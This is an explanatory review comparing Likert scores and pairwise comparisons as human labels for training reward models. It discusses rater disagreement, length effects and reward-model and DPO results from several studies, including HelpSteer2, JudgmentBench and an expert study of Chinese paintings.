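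All three language model judges in the study agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points, which is harder to explain by equal noise. The two groups may have different standards, or the experts' labels may be noisier. A useful control would form two mixed groups, each with one expert and one crowdworker. If those groups chose opposite winners just as often as the expert and crowdworker groups did, expertise wouldn't explain the reversals.

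Whether such disagreement matters depends on how the developer uses the labels. In MultiPref, labels from experts and crowdworkers produced the same ranking of the six models because differences on single pairs mostly canceled out. Jha estimates an 86% chance that the ranking would change with ten models, since their scores would be closer together. A reward model learns from each pair separately, so a stable ranking of models doesn't show that the reward model's training labels are sound.

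Asking raters the same question more than once is a more direct way to tell error from differences in preference. If two raters keep giving opposite answers to the same pair, they have different preferences or have understood the instructions differently, and asking for their reasons can usually settle which. If they change their answers from one day to the next, the labels are noisy and averaging more of them will help.

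Averaging raters' scores doesn't help when tastes differ, because it removes the disagreement from the reward model's training data. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on HelpSteer2's combined scores. The average gap between the rewards it gave two responses was 1.57 on pairs where raters agreed and nearly as large, 1.34, on contested pairs, where raters strongly preferred opposite responses. They then trained a model to predict the whole distribution of raters' scores instead. Given one contested and one agreed pair, this model would identify the contested one about 65% of the time, while the standard models did slightly worse than guessing.

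Such training requires the individual labels. Jha couldn't compare groups of raters in HelpSteer2 because the standard release contains only combined scores and doesn't identify the raters. A developer who commissions labels should store every original label, including any that a filter later removes, with an anonymous rater number and the order in which the responses appeared.

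## Experiments that compare the formats on the same responses

Llama 2 and HelpSteer used different prompts, responses and raters as well as different answer formats, so comparing them can't show which format is better. A fairer test has people judge the same material in both formats. Wang and colleagues did this with chatbot answers for HelpSteer2-Preference, and Zhao and colleagues with Chinese paintings. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) gave the same answers to two groups of crowdworkers, one for each format. For JudgmentBench, Yang and colleagues asked lawyers to judge AI-written legal documents.

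| | Material | Judges | Use of the two formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | HelpSteer2's pairs of answers | Three to five raters per pair | Same people in the same task, scores first |
| Bansal and colleagues | 500 pairs of answers | 26 crowdworkers | 13 people scored and 13 others compared |
| Yang and colleagues | Documents for 30 legal tasks | 51 lawyers | Each lawyer used one format per task |
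| Zhao and colleagues | 150 paintings | 15 experts | Same people, scores first, comparisons after a two-day break |

### Do scores and comparisons favor the same response?

The answers in the crowdworker study came from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. One group scored each answer from 1 to 7, while the other chose the better answer in each pair or called them equal. Bansal and colleagues combined three people's judgments in each format and checked whether the answer with the higher score was also the one that people chose:

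| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First scored higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second scored higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats gave different results for 59.4% of the pairs. In most of these, one format gave a tie and the other a winner; the formats picked opposite winners in 14.2% of all pairs. They gave the same result for the remaining 40.6%, which is poor agreement because chance alone would produce about 33% (unweighted kappa = 0.11).

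Much of this disagreement may have little to do with the format. In the same study, one crowdworker's comparison matched the majority label of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one of the two labels was a tie. The scores and the comparisons matched 63.1% of the time under the same rule, so people who used different formats disagreed about as much as people who used the same one. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because a majority label from three people should vary less than one person's label. A second group of crowdworkers making the same comparisons would have shown how much disagreement to expect without a change of format.

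Bansal and colleagues also collected scores with the two answers in a pair shown side by side, using the same 1-to-7 scale as when the answers were scored separately. The two sets of scores disagreed on 58% of pairs. Seeing the answers together may have changed people's judgment, as in Hsee's experiments with dictionaries, or the labels may have been noisy.

The raters' explanations suggest that the format had some effect. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question that followed a long list of rules, and both answers broke some of them. Raters who scored the answers separately gave the first 4, 4 and 5, and the second 2, 1 and 2, mostly because of the broken rules. But two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the second. One said it made more sense, and the other found the first boring in comparison. Scoring one answer at a time seems to have encouraged people to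 check it against the instructions, though a single example can't establish a general pattern.

HelpSteer2-Preference shows much closer agreement. The difference between two responses' helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength and direction of the preference, which means it accounts for about 81% of the variation in preference. But raters scored both responses immediately before comparing them, and someone who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 2 is unlikely to call the second one better. Wang and colleagues also removed outlying labels, which makes the two sets of labels agree more.

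Raters' written explanations point to the same qualities as the scores. A language model found that 77.5% of the explanations discussed helpfulness, 61.4% correctness, 30.3% coherence, 23.6% verbosity and 8.0% complexity. Again, the raters had just scored those five qualities, which probably influenced the reasons they gave.

Wang and colleagues argue that comparisons record finer distinctions than ratings, because raters preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because raters couldn't declare a tie. Random choices between equally good responses often enter the dataset as a consistent preference, and could produce a large part of the 45.5%. Rounding could account for some of the rest, because average scores of 2.67 and 3.33 both become 3.

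### Can raters recover a known order?

Agreement between formats doesn't show which one is right when they differ. Yang and colleagues therefore set the correct ranking of their documents in advance. For each legal task, they prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write documents that were excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities, including depth, precision and completeness. Each lawyer saw one document of each level. For some tasks the lawyer scored all three with a rubric, and for others compared them in pairs, with no option for a tie.

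Each JudgmentBench rubric is a checklist of 2 to 26 items for a single task, unlike HelpSteer's Likert scales, whose anchors apply to any prompt. A lawyer awards points for each required element, subtracts points for faults such as invented facts, and adds up the total.

Suppose a checklist item gives two points for naming the contract clause that lets a buyer withdraw. Two memos that name the clause both get two points, even if only one explains it well. A HelpSteer rater could give the better explanation a higher helpfulness score. The results for these checklists therefore don't show how well Likert attributes would have done.

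| | Pairwise choices | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgments that match the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rank correlation is 1 when the judgments put the three levels in the intended order and −1 when they reverse it. The difference between the formats looks much larger in this correlation than in the success rate of single judgments, because Yang and colleagues pooled all the lawyers' judgments for each task before calculating it. Between 11 and 23 lawyers compared each pair of levels. If 17 lawyers judge independently and each is right 66.9% of the time, their majority is right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54.2% of the time, the majority is right about 64% of the time. A developer who pays for one judgment per pair should therefore expect an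 advantage closer to 13 percentage points than to the difference between correlations of 0.908 and 0.150.

The better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so a lawyer could have done very well by always choosing the longer document. To test the role of length, Yang and colleagues had Claude rewrite the weaker document in each pair so that it was longer than the excellent one. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 such pairs again. They chose the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the change.

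If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, and the rewriting changed nothing else, the effect of length is half of the drop, or 13.3 points. The lawyers had originally done 20.3 points better than guessing, so length would account for about 66% of that advantage. At equal length, they would have chosen the excellent document about 57% of the time. This is only slightly above the rubrics' 54.2%, but the rubric figure covers all the pairs at their original lengths, and nobody tested how rubric scores respond to longer documents.

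A longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions, and the rewritten documents may have improved as they grew, so length isn't necessarily a bias here. The size of the difference in length also had no clear effect in the original comparisons, where lawyers chose the intended winner 64.0% of the time when the lengths were closest and 65.7% when they were furthest apart. The estimate of the share unrelated to length is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 57%.

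A disadvantage of the rubrics was that about three quarters of the scores were ties when Yang and colleagues compared documents of different levels item by item. The items they examined mostly concerned completeness, but the prompts had also varied five other qualities. A checklist with more items about reasoning and nuance might have separated the documents better.

The intended order may also be wrong, so a lawyer who disagrees with it hasn't necessarily misjudged the documents. Lawyers with four to seven years of experience chose the intended winner in 74.3% of comparisons, but those with at least 20 years did so in only 55.7%. The most experienced lawyers may have been less careful, or they may have disagreed that the documents meant to be excellent were better.

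### The cost of agreement

Pairwise choices took less than half as long as rubric scores in JudgmentBench, but this advantage depends on the number of items. Each JudgmentBench task had three documents, which form three pairs, so both formats required three judgments. In the painting study, each category had 50 paintings, which form 1,225 pairs. Zhao and colleagues used half of these pairs, but the experts spent about 108 hours on comparisons and 7 hours on scores.

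The experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they scored them. Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's judgments into a ranking and calculated Kendall's W, which is 1 if all experts rank the paintings identically and close to 0 if their rankings are unrelated. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. The experts had also sorted the paintings into high, medium and low quality in a discussion. For sets of three paintings, one of each quality, rankings from comparisons matched the order from the discussion 92% of the time, and rankings from scores did so 86% of the time.

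Part of this advantage comes from collecting more data. Each painting appeared in about 24 pairs but received only one score per expert for each quality. To compare the formats on the same pairs, Zhao and colleagues also converted the scores into winners, losers and ties. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs in the direct comparisons and 28.7% in the converted scores. Direct comparison still led to more agreement, but it took the experts about 15 times as long.

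Scores look better than comparisons when time is limited. The ranking from one expert's comparisons correlated at 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons, while the ranking from three experts' scores correlated at 0.910 with the ranking from all five experts' scores. Covering every category takes about 22 hours with one expert comparing and about 4 hours with three experts scoring. Because each ranking was checked against the five-expert ranking in the same format, the correlations measure how stable the rankings are, not how accurate.

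### Which labels train a better reward model?

For a developer, agreement matters mainly because it may lead to a better reward model. Wang and colleagues tested this directly by training Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on HelpSteer2's scores or on its preference labels:

| Labels and training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Scores, helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Scores, all five attributes | 92.4 |
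| Preferences, plain Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Preferences, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Preferences, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Preferences, plain loss, starting from the helpfulness model | 92.7 |
| Preferences, margin loss, starting from the helpfulness model | 93.0 |
| Preferences, scaled loss, starting from the helpfulness model | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between scores and preferences matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels. The 0.3-point difference between the best score-only model and the best preference-only model supports this. But the evidence that strength labels are necessary is mixed, because the margin loss also uses them and did no better than the plain loss when training started from scratch.

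Most of the differences are too small to interpret with confidence. The choice of test pairs alone would typically move a score near 93% by about half a point. The team also tested four saved versions of the model from each training run on RewardBench and reported the highest score, so the results are somewhat optimistic, and some of the differences may reflect which versions happened to score well.

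The training data also differed. The models trained on scores had more examples, about 10,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, including many near-ties. The preference models learned only from the clearer pairs that remained after filtering. Removing doubtful pairs helped the best preference model about as much as any change of format. Restoring the pairs with widely spread labels lowered its score from 93.7 to 92.7, and it fell to 92.3 when every rater's label was also used instead of the closest three.

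The best result came from using both kinds of labels. To test whether the preferences had added information, the team converted the helpfulness scores into winners and losers and used these for the second stage of training instead. The model scored 92.9, no better than the 93.0 it had started with, while the real preferences raised it to 93.7. The preferences therefore seem to contain something that the scores don't. But they are also a second judgment of every pair, so the gain could have come from averaging out mistakes. Training on another round of helpfulness scores would have shown whether the comparison format itself was responsible for the gain.

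The order of training also matters. A model trained on preferences first and helpfulness scores second reached only 92.2. Wang and colleagues explain that preference training produces rewards as low as −35, so the model starts the second stage far from the 0 to 4 scores it must predict.

Written reasons didn't improve the results. The team trained a model to read both responses, write a comparison in the style of the raters' explanations and then name the winner. It scored 88.1, and a version that only named the winner scored 90.0.

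RewardBench no longer separates good methods well. By October 2024, several models on its leaderboard scored between 93 and 94. Researchers now have a harder successor, RewardBench 2, but nobody has repeated this comparison of formats on it with the same labels.

Training a language model directly on the labels produced a larger difference. Wang and colleagues applied DPO once with the collected preferences and once with preferences derived from the helpfulness scores:

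| Training labels | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| Collected preferences | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| Preferences derived from scores | 32.6 | 47.7 |

Training on the collected preferences gave better results on both tests, and the 7.8-point lead on AlpacaEval is more than three times its standard error. This is good evidence against collecting scores and converting them into pairs for DPO. However, neither set of labels improved the starting model's result on Arena Hard, which has many coding questions. Both tests use a language model to compare two answers, so they may also favor models trained on comparisons.

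### The test format can change the winner

Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B. Crowdworkers judged the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003, on 553 prompts. Some compared the two answers directly, and others scored each one separately.

When people evaluated answers by comparing them, the reward model trained on comparisons raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 points, and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points. Comparison labels therefore looked clearly better when the evaluation also used comparisons, but there was no real difference when it used scores.

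Comparison labels lost their advantage when humans were the judges, but the 0.7-point difference against them is well within chance. Ties may also have reduced the differences in the scoring test, because separate scores produce many ties and each tie counts as half a win for both sides.

The reversal was clearer when GPT-3.5 Turbo was the judge. Bansal and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller reward models:

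| | Reward model trained on scores | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate when the judge scores answers | 47.7% | 42.0% |
| Win rate when the judge compares answers | 43.9% | 47.3% |

The pattern remained when the scores were converted into pairs and both reward models were trained with the same loss, so it comes from the labels rather than the loss. But GPT-3.5 Turbo had also produced all the training labels, because there were too few human labels. If it favors certain features when it scores and others when it compares, each reward model would learn that bias and have an advantage when tested in the same format. The results with human judges have less of this problem, and they show a smaller effect.

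### Combining scores and comparisons

Scores and comparisons have different weaknesses, so a developer may want to collect both. In the painting study, nobody compared a landscape with a portrait, so the comparisons ranked the paintings within each category but couldn't show whether the best landscape was as good as the best portrait. The scores put all the paintings on one scale from 1 to 5, but the experts used it in very different ways.

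Zhao and colleagues combined the two by using comparisons for the order and a few scores for the scale. For each category and quality, they chose up to six reference paintings whose scores the experts agreed on most, spread over levels 2, 3 and 4. They then estimated a strength q for every painting from the comparisons, while pulling the reference paintings toward values that matched their scores. A final formula converts strength into a score:

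score = 1 + 4 × σ(a·q + b)

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, and a and b are numbers fitted to the reference paintings. If a were 1 and b were 0, strengths of −1, 0 and 1 would become scores of 2.1, 3.0 and 3.9. The formula keeps every score between 1 and 5 and the paintings in the same order.

To see what the reference scores contributed, Zhao and colleagues calculated the strengths with two statistical methods. The two sets of final scores differed by an average of 0.157 points with reference paintings and 0.282 points without them. The distributions of the scores matched in all 15 combinations of category and quality with reference paintings, but in only 8 without them.

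This shows that a few agreed scores make the scale less dependent on the choice of method. The final scores could not be checked for correctness, because there was no independent measure of a painting's quality. Both methods also used the same reference paintings and conversion formula, which would bring their results closer together in any case.

The combined labels may also be useful for training. Zhao and colleagues had an AI model judge thousands of other paintings and then trained it on its own judgments. Its rankings correlated with the experts' combined scores at 0.557 after training on its direct scores, 0.628 after training on majority votes from its comparisons, and 0.709 after training on comparisons converted into scores. The experts' combined scores rely heavily on comparisons, which could favor the last two methods, but the three methods finished in the same order against the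 experts' average ratings.

NVIDIA's best reward model was also trained on scores before comparisons, but its final rewards lost the original scale. A later version was first trained on scores from 0 to 4, but its rewards for the responses in RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. A developer who needs scores with a fixed meaning would have to hold some responses at known values while training on comparisons, as Zhao and colleagues did with paintings. They tested this on only 150 works of one art form, and chatbot prompts vary far more.

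### Which question each study answers

Bansal and colleagues measured whether two formats produce consistent preferences for the same answers, and Zhao and colleagues measured whether experts agree with each other more in one format than in the other. Yang and colleagues tested whether lawyers could recover an order the researchers had set beforehand. Only Wang and colleagues tested which human labels train a better reward model. High agreement among raters can't show which labels those are, because raters can share a preference for longer answers that the developer doesn't want the model to learn.
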